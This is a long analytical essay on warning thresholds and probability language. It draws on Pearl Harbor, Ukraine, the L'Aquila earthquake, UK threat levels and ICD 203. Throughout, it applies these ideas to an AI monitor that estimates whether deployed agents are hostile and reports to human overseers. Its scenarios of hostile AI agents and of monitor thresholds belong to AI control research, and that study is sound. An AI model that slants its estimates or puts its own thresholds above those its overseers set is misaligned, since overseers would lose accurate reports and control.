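An analyst who gives only probabilities still has to decide when to give them. A monitor that watches thousands of agents estimates a probability of hostility for each one, and no overseer can read them all. The monitor needs a reporting threshold, the probability above which a case is worth the overseer's attention. This threshold is separate from the threshold for action, and often much lower.

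Suppose that reading a report and checking the agent takes £3,000 of the payroll overseer's staff time, and that the check always shows whether the agent is hostile. Without a report, the agent keeps running, for an average loss of 100p, in thousands of pounds. With a report, the overseer pays 3 for the check and suspends the agent only if it is hostile, for an average loss of 3 + 40p. The report is worth sending when

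100p > 3 + 40p

p > 3/60, or 5 per cent

The same overseer shouldn't suspend an unchecked agent when the estimated probability is below 40 per cent. On a busy day, when the staff time is worth £12,000, the reporting threshold rises to 20 per cent, although the evidence and the threshold for suspension haven't changed.

A monitor cannot determine from evidence about an agent whether to use a reporting threshold of 5 or 20 per cent. Even a monitor that never recommends anything must use some threshold, and its silence about everything below that threshold will look like reassurance.

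### Alerting now or waiting

The overseer also has to choose when to act. Suppose the monitor puts the probability that the payroll agent is hostile at 60 per cent, and an hour-long check would settle the question. Suspending the agent now gives an average loss of 40. The loss from waiting depends on how quickly a hostile agent would strike. If it has a 10 per cent chance of striking within the hour, the average loss from waiting is 27.6, so it is better to wait. If that chance is 60 per cent, the average loss rises to 45.6 and it is better to suspend the agent now, even though the probability that the agent is hostile hasn't changed.

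*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an intelligence analyst who can alert a decision maker now or wait for more signals. At each step, the analyst updates the probable state of the crisis, allowing for unreliable sources, and projects it forward to get the probability of an attack in each coming period. The analyst then calculates the expected loss from alerting at each possible time. If the loss is lowest for alerting now, the analyst sends the alert. Otherwise, the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

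The answer depends on the following:

- the cost of an alert, including the response to it
- the loss if an attack comes without enough warning
- the lead time, which is how long the response takes
- how far new signals might change the probabilities
- how much the decision maker prefers a later cost to an earlier one.

The model has to assign a positive penalty to each alert. Otherwise, the analyst's best strategy in the model would be to warn of the worst possible crisis immediately, without considering false alarms.

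Blum and Paté-Cornell try the model on Pearl Harbor, starting on 27 November 1941. American stations had last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers the day before, and naval intelligence took the silence that followed to mean that the carriers were in port. In the model, carriers crossing the open Pacific would probably be silent too, so each silent half-day makes an attack on Hawaii slightly more probable. The model begins with an 86 per cent chance that the carriers' target is Manila Bay and a 10 per cent chance that it is Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. An attack on Oahu never becomes probable, and even on 6 December the model gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of one within a week.

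Yet the model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the chance of one was too small to see on the paper's graph. This is because of an assumption that a surprise attack there would be 100,000 times as costly as an alert, which sets the action threshold at 0.001 per cent. Grabo suggested that a 10 per cent chance, 10,000 times that threshold, would have been enough to disperse the fleet.

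The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii. Listing only the most likely targets amounts to setting a reporting threshold by probability alone. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that a warning should also cover unlikely attacks that would do great harm.

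Their date for the alert isn't evidence that a real analyst would have got it right. They searched senior officials' papers for the relative losses from an attack and an alert, didn't find them, and relied on their own sense of history. The result is most sensitive to the loss they assigned to an attack, but it also depends on technical choices of the kind that worried Douglas. If the carriers are bound for Oahu and have a 5 per cent chance of staying in the same area for any 12 hours, the model gives a 57 per cent chance that they strike by 11 December. If the chance of staying put is 40 per cent, the chance of a strike by then falls to 3 per cent. A modeller who feared missing an attack would have a reason to prefer the 5 per cent assumption.

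### Can the reader supply the costs in advance?

Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst knows how bad the decision maker considers each kind of error and has adopted that judgment, because analysts aren't supposed to express their own preferences. The philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed something similar for science. As *Project(ion) Management* explains, users and researchers agree when planning the research on what to find out and which errors to try harder to avoid. The researchers can then justify their methods by that agreement instead of by their own values.

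Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, thinks such a brief is impossible in practice. Suppose you want to cross the road in front of a truck, and you ask an expert whether you have time. Telling the expert to err on the side of safety doesn't help unless you say by how much. Winsberg also thinks that experts can't fully separate their beliefs from their values, even by introspection, so they can't tell you which values went into their advice. His example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, which divided drinkers into five wealth groups. Ten groups would have shown whether the policy harmed the very poorest, and how much that matters depends on how one weighs poverty against lives saved. No brief could cover every preference that bears on such choices.

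This argument is persuasive about large research models that serve a whole country. It is less persuasive about an overseer with one agent and two options, who can say "by how much" in a single number by judging one miss to be as bad as 19 needless suspensions. Similarly, the truck expert could give you the probability of getting across and let you decide whether to try. Winsberg's objection still applies to how the expert reached that probability, or how a monitor's developers chose its training data. He suggests that users take part in those choices, but admits that they would need the experts to explain the choices and that the explanations could also reflect the experts' values.

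The analyst's choices therefore need different treatment.

| Choice | What to do about the judgment of errors |
|---|---|
| Whether the probability is high enough to act on | Remove it by reporting the probability |
| Which verbal band to use | Remove it by giving a number |
| How to read an ambiguous piece of evidence | Disclose it, with the estimate on each reading |
| Which data and methods to use | Disclose the main choices and test some alternatives |
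| What to investigate, and which cases to report | Get the reader's costs and workload in advance |
| When to stop checking and report | Get the reader's costs and lead time in advance |

The entry on data and methods is the weakest, because developers can disclose only the choices they know they have made. The last two rows depend on the reader having worked out how harmful each kind of error would be, and the Pearl Harbor documents suggest that even people preparing for war may not write this down. When an overseer hasn't supplied that judgment, the monitor's developers have to choose a reporting threshold themselves. They can at least state the threshold, so that the overseer knows what to infer when the monitor reports nothing.

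## Should the people who estimate a threat also press for action?

Even when an analyst reports a sound probability in good time, the recipient may not act on it, either because they weighed the drawbacks of acting and decided against it or because they never read the report. Officers who specialise in warning worry most about unread reports, and many of them think an analyst must persuade people as well as inform them.

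### The case for pressing

Grabo writes that a decision maker "must know that he has been warned", and must trust those who warn him enough to act. A probability buried in a daily summary may neither alert him nor earn his trust. Intelligence services usually send a series of reports, each a little graver than the last, rather than one clear-cut warning, so a busy reader may not notice when the danger becomes serious. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* adds that several officials handle information before it reaches a decision maker, and any of them may misread it.

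Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, tried to establish what specialists mean by warning. He had been a senior analyst in the US Defense Warning Network, and he used grounded theory, a method in which a researcher labels the ideas in a body of material and builds a theory from the labels. He began with articles, manuals and book chapters, then spoke to 11 people in American intelligence and added notes from a workshop of about 25. This gave him 265 distinct labels, which he sorted into four themes. He stopped when new conversations no longer changed the groups. From the themes he drew seven principles:

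- Warning counteracts surprise.
- It needs a distinct mindset, concerned with possibilities over probabilities.
- It must leave enough time to decide and act.
- The work runs from finding new threats to ranking and tracking them.
- A warning is an explicit communication to someone with the authority to act.
- It must persuade decision makers and bring them to a decision.
- It depends on the relationship between intelligence officers and policymakers.

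Proctor uses "possibilities over probabilities" to criticise analysts who report only the most likely outcome. Suppose a service watches 30 unrelated threats, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening this year. In each case the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, but there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one threat becomes real, so an analyst who writes "no attack expected" 30 times will probably be wrong at least once. Analysts can fix this without pressing anyone to act, by reporting the unlikely events along with their probabilities. Leaving out the probabilities, as the phrase literally suggests, would give a decision maker nothing to compare with an action threshold, since almost anything is possible.

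The principle about persuasion is harder to reconcile with a separate estimate. Proctor found that older writing on warning, much of it about surprise attack, mostly expected a warning to produce action. The serving officers he spoke to overwhelmingly thought it should produce a decision, which could be to do nothing. He adopts their view in what he calls explicit warning, in which an officer addresses a particular person with the authority to act, makes sure they recognise the message as a warning, and finds out whether it led to a decision. Proctor gives this work to "heralds" and "advocates". Heralds put the message clearly and in familiar language. Advocates learn the decision maker's priorities and find the best route for the message, perhaps through a trusted colleague, but they don't recommend an outcome.

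Proctor's study is good evidence of how specialists understand their work, but it can't show that persuasive warnings prevent more attacks. Proctor also accepts that another researcher could build a different theory from the same material.

### Correct warnings that nobody used

Proctor repeats a story in which Henry Kissinger told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Proctor also cites the scholar Erik Dahl, who argued after the Covid-19 pandemic that analysts "can and must be ready to push harder" when they feel nobody is listening.

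A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer makes a related complaint in The Cipher Brief, an online publication on national security. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning. But governments imposed their most consequential sanctions, and greatly increased their supply of weapons, only after the invasion. The officer was by then running a company's intelligence team, which made a similar forecast, and the company moved its people before the invasion began.

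This is weak evidence that analysts should push harder, because the United States had already pushed the Ukraine warning unusually hard. The officer blames the recipients, saying that nobody has the job of turning a warning into a decision, many officials don't know what to do with a probability, and officials are blamed personally for acting on a false alarm but share the blame for a miss.

Uneven blame can greatly shift the threshold at which an official acts. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad for the country as a false alarm, so officials should act when the probability of a threat exceeds 10 per cent. An official who expects all the blame for a false alarm but only a quarter of the blame for a miss will wait until the probability passes 31 per cent. An analyst could try to compensate by pressing for action on threats between 10 and 31 per cent, but would have to guess how much each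 official feared blame. The officer proposes instead that senior leaders defend subordinates who act prudently on sound intelligence, even when the threat doesn't materialise. That would bring the official's threshold closer to the country's without distorting anyone's estimate.

The comparison between the company and the governments is also of limited use because their decisions carried different risks. A company can move its staff and later bring them back. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and imposing them early gives up a threat that might still deter an invasion. Governments may have been wrong to wait, but having the same forecast as the company didn't mean they had to act at the same time. The officer's other examples, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023, are all disasters that happened. To know whether officials ignore too many warnings, we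 would also have to count the ones they were right to ignore.

### The rule against advocacy

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids American intelligence analysts to distort or shape an assessment in order to advocate a policy. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the requirement of political independence comes from an act of Congress, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

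The best argument for the rule is that it protects the estimate. An analyst who wants the fleet to leave harbour has a reason to call an attack 30 per cent likely when the evidence supports 12. Even if the analyst reports 12, a reader who knows about the preference may discount the figure. The analyst may also know little about what moving the fleet would disrupt, and won't have to answer to the public for it.

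The rule still lets analysts say a lot. Besides stating likelihood in standard terms, they must deliver their work in time for readers to use it and explain what it implies. They may discuss "factors affecting opportunities for action". They should consider unlikely events with severe consequences, and they must not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong. So an analyst could write, "The ships need two days to disperse, and an attack could come in three," but not, "Disperse the ships." The difference is sometimes small, because telling a policymaker that only one option remains, and that it expires at noon, strongly suggests taking it.

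How a service measures success can undermine the rule. Proctor points out that if a warning counts as a success only when someone acts, analysts are in effect advocating action, even if they don't say which. They would also have little reason to report that a danger had receded. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) rejects the division of warnings into successes and failures and proposes a spectrum between them.

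### The L'Aquila earthquake

Experts and officials can also press people to stay calm. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed residents of the region by predicting a larger earthquake from radon measurements, a method that seismologists consider unproven. On 31 March, the day after a magnitude 4.1 shock, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought members of its expert advisory body, the Major Risks Commission, to the city for a meeting that lasted about an hour. In an earlier phone call, which police recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

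At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one that hit the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out. Residents heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, in a television interview recorded before the meeting. He said that the scientific community saw no danger, because the small shocks were discharging energy, and that the situation looked favourable. When the reporter asked whether everyone should go and have a glass of wine, he agreed. He was wrong about the energy, because a series of small shocks makes a large one more likely, though usually still improbable.

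The large earthquake came in the early hours of 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left their homes after a strong shock and spent the night outdoors. Relatives of some of the dead said the official reassurance had persuaded their families to stay inside.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result a year later.

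Boschi's statement was defensible as an estimate, although it contained no number. De Bernardinis replaced it with a conclusion he had announced before the experts met. Telling scientists to stick to estimates wouldn't have prevented this. A published probability might at least have let residents notice that De Bernardinis had changed "unlikely" to "no danger".

The Civil Protection Department asked for outside advice on 11 May 2009, well before the trial. Ten scientists from nine countries formed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which released its findings that October and its full report in 2011. In *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, the commission's chair, Jordan (2013), summarises its main recommendation that scientists should estimate the hazard, while civil protection authorities and individuals decide what to do about it.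 The commission also wanted short-term probabilities to be made public, and alert procedures to be negotiated with the people who would use them.

### How the separation works in practice

Marzocchi (2014), a member of the commission, applies the weather forecasters' cost-loss rule to earthquakes in *Coping with natural risk in the XXI century*. He has scientists supply the probability and decision makers supply the costs, and he stresses that any resulting threshold has no scientific meaning.

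A series of shocks can make a destructive earthquake 100 to 1,000 times as likely in a given week, but the chance still rarely reaches 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, acting makes sense only if a miss would be at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Marzocchi thinks that evacuating a large population is never rational at such odds. But someone who lives in a fragile stone house and can stay with a cousin for a week has reason to act at a far lower probability than a mayor who would have to empty the city. One official instruction to leave or stay can't suit both. Marzocchi suggests conditional advice instead, for example that people whose homes might collapse may wish to spend less time in them.

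Italy has adopted only part of this. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* that the country has produced weekly forecasts since 2013, including expected losses, but that only authorised staff could see them. The government had only recently shared them with regional authorities, to start a discussion about how to use them. So 15 years after the earthquake, the individuals whom the commission counted among the decision makers still had no access. New Zealand, by contrast, has published its forecasts since 2010, and the US Geological Survey has issued aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018.

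In a May 2026 preprint written with a task force that included Italian civil protection officials, Marzocchi and Montanari observe that people often fail to separate probability estimates from warning decisions, even though the idea sounds appealing. For example, tsunami warning centres in the Mediterranean and north-east Atlantic have traditionally looked up the alert level in a matrix, based on the earthquake's expected characteristics. The designers build caution into the matrix, which fixes a balance between false alarms and missed tsunamis that often nobody has explicitly chosen.

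The preprint's alternative is to run several models, weight them, and tie the alert to a percentile of the results. Suppose 20 per cent of the weighted results show a wave higher than one metre. A rule that triggers an alert when the 90th percentile is above one metre would trigger one here, but a rule based on the median wouldn't. Choosing the 90th percentile means issuing an alert when the probability of a wave that high exceeds 10 per cent. The officials who choose the percentile can see what probability they are acting on and defend that choice in public.

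### Threat levels and response levels

The United Kingdom applies a similar division to terrorism. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre and the security service MI5 set a national threat level. Sites such as stadiums and offices follow a separate response level. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, a police guide, lists the response level for each threat level.

| Threat level | Likelihood of an attack | Response level |
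|---|---|---|
| Low | Highly unlikely | Normal: routine security |
| Moderate | Possible but not likely | Normal: routine security |
| Substantial | Likely | Heightened: additional, sustainable security |
| Severe | Highly likely | Heightened: additional, sustainable security |
| Critical | Highly likely in the near future | Exceptional: maximum security |

The response also depends on how vulnerable each site is. An older guidance sheet, also called *Threat levels*, adds "judgements on acceptable risk" to its description of the heightened level, and those judgements involve costs. An airport and a village theatre can therefore accept the same estimate and take different precautions.

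*How the UK's terror threat levels work* (Heffer, 2026) reports that the centre raised the threat level to severe on 30 April 2026, after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in north London. Because "substantial" and "severe" share a response level, a move from one to the other changes the estimate without automatically changing the response. The two are not completely separate, however, because a site manager who just reads the response level off the table is using a threshold that the government chose. The threat level also doesn't indicate how much harm an attack would do, so "likely" could refer to a knife attack or a large bomb.

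The US Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in 2002, combined probability, severity and response in a single colour, from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The presidential directive behind it defined each level by risk, which included both the probability of an attack and how serious it could be. Like the phrase "high risk", orange could therefore mean that an attack was likely or that it could be severe. A member of the cabinet set the colour, and each colour came with protective measures for federal agencies.

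This made it hard to tell whether a change of colour reflected new evidence, greater caution or something else. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that other cabinet members had urged a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. The national level never fell below yellow. In 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and have an end date. British threat levels have no expiry date, according to *Terrorism and national emergencies*.

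### Asking for a decision without choosing it

Proctor's explicit warning offers a compromise between pressing for action and only filing an estimate. An AI monitor could report to the payroll overseer that there is a 12 per cent chance that the agent is hostile, that the payments go out at 4 p.m., and that suspending the agent after that won't prevent the loss. It could also request a decision by 3.30. This warning requires facts about how fast the threat could develop and how long a response takes, but not an estimate of what a suspension would cost the company.

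A monitor may try to persuade its readers, as long as it is trying to get them to believe what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 12 per cent chance of hostility, but one overseer thinks the chance is 1 per cent and another thinks it is 60. An honest monitor should try as hard to lower the second overseer's estimate as to raise the first's. A monitor that only argues for higher estimates is pressing for action, even if its reports don't recommend any.

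A deadline also eases a problem that Proctor describes. Early warnings leave plenty of options but rest on ambiguous evidence, so they often prompt no action. By the time the evidence is convincing, few options remain. If the warning includes the last moment at which each option will still work, the decision maker can judge whether to wait for better evidence.

The compromise fails if nobody answers in time, because silence has the same effect as a decision to do nothing. Suspending the filing agent leads to an average loss of £5,000, and leaving it running leads to one of £12,000. If the overseer answers only half of such warnings before the deadline, the average loss is £8,500. A standing instruction to suspend any agent whose estimate is above 5 per cent would reduce that loss to £5,000. The monitor would then act by itself, but on a threshold that the overseer had set. Marzocchi and Montanari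 likewise recommend that scientists and authorities agree on protocols before an emergency, partly so that a later inquiry can trace who decided what. Arrangements made in advance work only for situations that someone foresaw.

It also fails if the reader can't judge the options. A resident who learns that the chance of a destructive earthquake this week is 0.5 per cent may not know whether their house would withstand one. An overseer may not know whether stopping an agent halfway through a payroll run would corrupt the accounts. Such people are poorly placed to make a prompt decision. One solution is to involve them earlier. The CIA analyst Jack Davis's paper *Strategic Warning* describes warning as a way to help officials prevent or limit damage. Davis wanted those officials to take part from the choice of topics onwards. They would then understand the threat better, and analysts would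 learn the drawbacks of responding. But analysts who work so closely with officials may start to share their preferences.

When there is no time for that, an expert can give a recommendation that depends on how bad each kind of error would be for the reader. At a 12 per cent chance of hostility, the monitor could advise, "Suspend the agent if a miss would be more than about seven times as bad as a needless suspension." The filing and payroll overseers, whose ratios are 19 and 1.5, could both reach the right decision from this advice, provided that they can estimate their ratios.

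No wording will help much if the decision maker's private interests are the obstacle. An official who fears blame for a false alarm may fully understand a warning that puts the probability of a threat at 12 per cent, and still wait until the estimate reaches 31 per cent before acting. The analyst's best course may then be to send the estimate unaltered to someone else who has the authority to act and less to lose by doing so.

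## How do intelligence services put likelihood into words, and what do readers understand?

An honest estimate is useful only if the reader understands roughly the probability the analyst meant. Intelligence services mostly state probabilities in words, and they have known since 1951 that readers may interpret those words quite differently than intended.

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, NIE 29-51, on the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They judged that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The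 answer jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had in mind. The answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, yet all had approved the same sentence. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had agreed on the earlier ones. A draft that said "65 per cent" would have exposed the disagreement at once. It would also have been harder to get through a committee, which may be part of the reason people use vague phrases.

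### Kent's scale

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardise the vocabulary. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five categories: "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). Kent himself wasn't wholly consistent, because he treats "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but puts it at about 25 per cent in his note to readers.

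He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events that they could neither rule out nor give odds for, and never to modify the word. Under this rule, "serious possibility" is a mistake because it implies odds without specifying them.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Their better argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst picks the word. Kent granted this, adding "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." People who did like fixed scales used different ones. Photo-interpreters called an identification "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives they had considered, while military attachés put "possibly true" in the middle of their scale for grading reports.

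By the time Kent published his essay in 1964, he had long given up on an agreed vocabulary. According to a CIA headnote, his efforts to quantify judgments of likelihood "did not prevail". The same journal later published a survey by David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which reports general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement about the rest.

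### The American and British scales

Official scales came back later. ODNI, the office that oversees the American agencies, set seven probability bands in ICD 203, its 2015 directive on analytic standards. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, which also has seven.

| US terms | US range (per cent) | UK term | UK range (per cent) |
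|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5 | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | About 10–20 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45 | Unlikely | About 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | About 40 to just under 50 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80 | Likely or probable | About 55–75 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95 | Highly likely | About 80–90 |
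| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | About 95 to just under 100 |

American analysts should use only one of the two sets of terms. If they mix them, they must add a note that both sets express the same probabilities.

The American bands meet at their edges, but the British ones have gaps between them, so a British analyst who puts the chance at 22 per cent has to move it up or down to find a word. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a reader could easily take the first phrase as reassurance and the second as a warning.

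Both scales are imprecise at the low end, where the threshold for acting against a catastrophe often lies. If a series of small shocks raises the weekly chance of a destructive earthquake from 0.005 to 0.5 per cent, the earthquake is a "remote chance" on the British scale both before and after. The American scale has no term for anything below 1 per cent.

Neither scale seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's later amendments to its directive cover training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. In July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 203, under a notice that the agencies' policies were under review. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a new requirement to teach analysts how to avoid political bias, which does not change the probability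 ranges. The British guidance, published on 24 March 2025, mentions no change to its ranges.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. The analyst should instead write two sentences: "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because three independent sources agree."

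A 2019 research paper, released by ODNI in 2024, describes the years of confusion that led to the rule. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give their level of confidence but didn't define confidence. Most agencies adopted "high", "moderate" and "low", then disagreed about the criteria for each label. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts working on the most important products to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 directive extended this to all analysts and listed some possible bases for confidence, including the quantity and quality of sources. But the paper found that the confusion continued, and that "moderate"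 seemed to have become the default.

A hurried reader may take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". The complaints show that readers were confused, but not how many made this mistake. Stating confidence and likelihood in separate sentences should make the mistake less common, but it can't help a reader who doesn't know that the two are different.

It is also unclear which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. The ODNI paper says it is nonsensical to report with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. In *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, the arms control specialist Lewis (2008) makes a similar complaint about a real example from the 2007 American estimate on Iran's nuclear programme: "low confidence that Iran probably has imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material". Lewis asks how evidence that inspires so little confidence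 can make anything probable.

An analyst can reasonably say "probably" on thin evidence if the word means 60 per cent and one more report might move the figure to 30 or 80. "Almost certainly" is harder to justify, because thin evidence should usually leave an estimate close to the base rate. But the base rate may itself be extreme. If 1 agent in 1,000 is hostile and a monitor has seen almost nothing of a particular agent, there is still "almost no chance" that this one is hostile.

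Lewis also suspects that low confidence mostly gives officials permission to ignore an estimate they dislike. They can do that easily with a bare label, since it doesn't indicate what to do about the weakness. British analysts must also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. A monitor could do the same by reporting a 12 per cent chance of hostility that will fall to 3 per cent or rise to 45 once someone recovers a missing log. The filing overseer, who suspends above 5 per cent, and the payroll overseer, who suspends above 40, would both learn that the log could change their decision.

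### How readers interpret the words

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested eight official terms, the seven British ones and the American "roughly even chance", on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw a chart of people with links to an insurgent group and used the term on each link to estimate how likely that person was to be a member. The table compares the middle of each official range with the participants' median answer.

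| Term | Intended (per cent) | Median answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5 | 30 |
| Highly unlikely | 15 | 10 |
| Unlikely | 30 | 30 |
| Realistic possibility | 45 | 60 |
| Roughly even chance | 50 | 50 |
| Likely | 65 | 70 |
| Highly likely | 85 | 85 |
| Almost certain | 97.5 | 95 |

Most of the medians are close to what the British and American services intend, but the exceptions are bad for a warning system. The typical participant thought that a "remote chance" was three times as likely as "highly unlikely", when it should be much less likely. The filing overseer should leave an agent running if told there is a "remote chance" that it is hostile, but would suspend it if it read the phrase as the typical participant did. The typical participant also put "realistic possibility" above 50%, and so would think an event was probably going to happen when the analyst meant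 that it probably was not.

The participants also disagreed much more than the medians show. Individual answers for "remote chance" ran from 5 to 65 per cent, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 64 points across the eight terms. That gap depends only on the two most extreme answers for each term, so it exaggerates how far apart ordinary readers are. The participants were reading English as a foreign language, which may explain some of the trouble with "remote". But NATO members routinely share intelligence in English, so such misreadings matter in practice.

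To test whether pictures would do better, the researchers replaced the words in two other versions of the chart with lines of varying darkness or thickness. They scored how closely each person's answers rose with the intended probability, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Words averaged 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When an item came up a second time, participants repeated their earlier answer 84 per cent of the time for words, 63 per cent for darkness and 54 per cent for thickness.

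The scoring favoured the pictures because it didn't penalise the participants, about a fifth of the total, who took darker lines to mean a lower probability. But the pictures were also at a disadvantage because nobody had a key to the lines, which a real report would presumably include. The results give no reason to replace words with shading, and the experiment didn't compare either with plain percentages.

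Dhami and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that official numerical ranges for probability words have been "largely ineffective", because people find it hard to suppress the meanings they already attach to a word. A table at the back of a document also helps only the readers who look at it. A figure in the sentence, as in "unlikely (about 25 per cent)", ought to work better, since readers don't have to remember a scale or even know that one exists. They also still have the figure if the word seems to conflict with it.

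### The objections to numbers

The UK government says it uses words rather than numbers so that readers won't think a judgment is more exact than it is, since most judgments don't rest on quantitative data. American analysts gave much the same reason in their 2007 estimate on Iraq. Yet both governments now define these words with numerical ranges, so an analyst who writes "unlikely" is committing to a range. An analyst who can't tell 30 per cent from 33 can avoid false precision by writing "about 30 per cent" or "25 to 35 per cent".

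Even rough numbers mislead readers less than the official words do. Rounding a probability to the nearest ten percentage points changes it by at most five points, but a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean the middle of its official American range can be off by 12.5.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes four probability bands instead of seven. The analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, and that colleagues wasted time debating whether something was "likely" or "very likely". The complaint is fair, but broader bands are a poor remedy. The analyst uses "unlikely" for anything below 30 per cent, so the same word would describe a 1 per cent and a 28 per cent chance of sabotage. Numbers would preserve that distinction and also reduce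 the debate, because colleagues who favour 78 and 82 per cent are only four points apart.

Analysts may also fear blame. An analyst who gives an attack a 10 per cent chance will look foolish if it happens, while "serious possibility" is defensible either way. Kent thought that analysts half-consciously look for phrases that absolve them of responsibility. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that numbers protect honest experts if their employers judge them on many forecasts together. Judged this way, American weather forecasters have proved well calibrated on rain, and foreign policy experts generally overconfident. A service that uses only vague words can't learn whether its analysts are well calibrated or overconfident. A National Research Council report, sponsored by ODNI, recommended that analysts routinely give probabilities precise enough to check.

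Some of the reluctance to use numbers is cultural. Dhami and colleagues describe an attitude among analysts that their work is an art and they aren't mathematicians. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976 and dropped the experiment. Others doubt that readers can handle probabilities. But with rain forecasts, the public seems to understand "70 per cent" well enough and to be unsure whether it means rain for 70 per cent of the day, rain over 70 per cent of the area, or a 70 per cent chance of any rain at the weather station, which is the definition used in the United States. So a numerical probability needs a clearly defined event at least as much as a verbal one does.

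A harder problem is that numbers get separated from their caveats. Kent describes tables his office had to produce on how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts were guessing and said so in the text. They overprinted the tables in red with a warning not to use them without the text, because they feared someone would detach them. An AI monitor's "12 per cent" could just as easily end up on a dashboard without its caveats. Words lose their caveats too, but a percentage on its own probably looks more like a measurement. The best protection may be to put the main caveat on the same line as the figure.

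Analysts also face questions on which they have almost no evidence. Kent complained that policymakers wouldn't accept "impossible to estimate" and that they threatened to ask someone less qualified. Using "possible" without a modifier, as he proposed, is honest in such a case. But the policymaker still has to choose, and a very wide probability range would at least show how little the analyst can contribute.

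### How a warning gets into the wording

Vague phrases also let analysts make part of the warning decision without saying so. "Serious" in "serious possibility" can describe how likely an invasion is or how grave it would be. The board member who put the odds at 20 per cent could have accepted the word because a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia might start a wider war. If so, he was considering the harm a missed warning could do, and readers had no way to tell.

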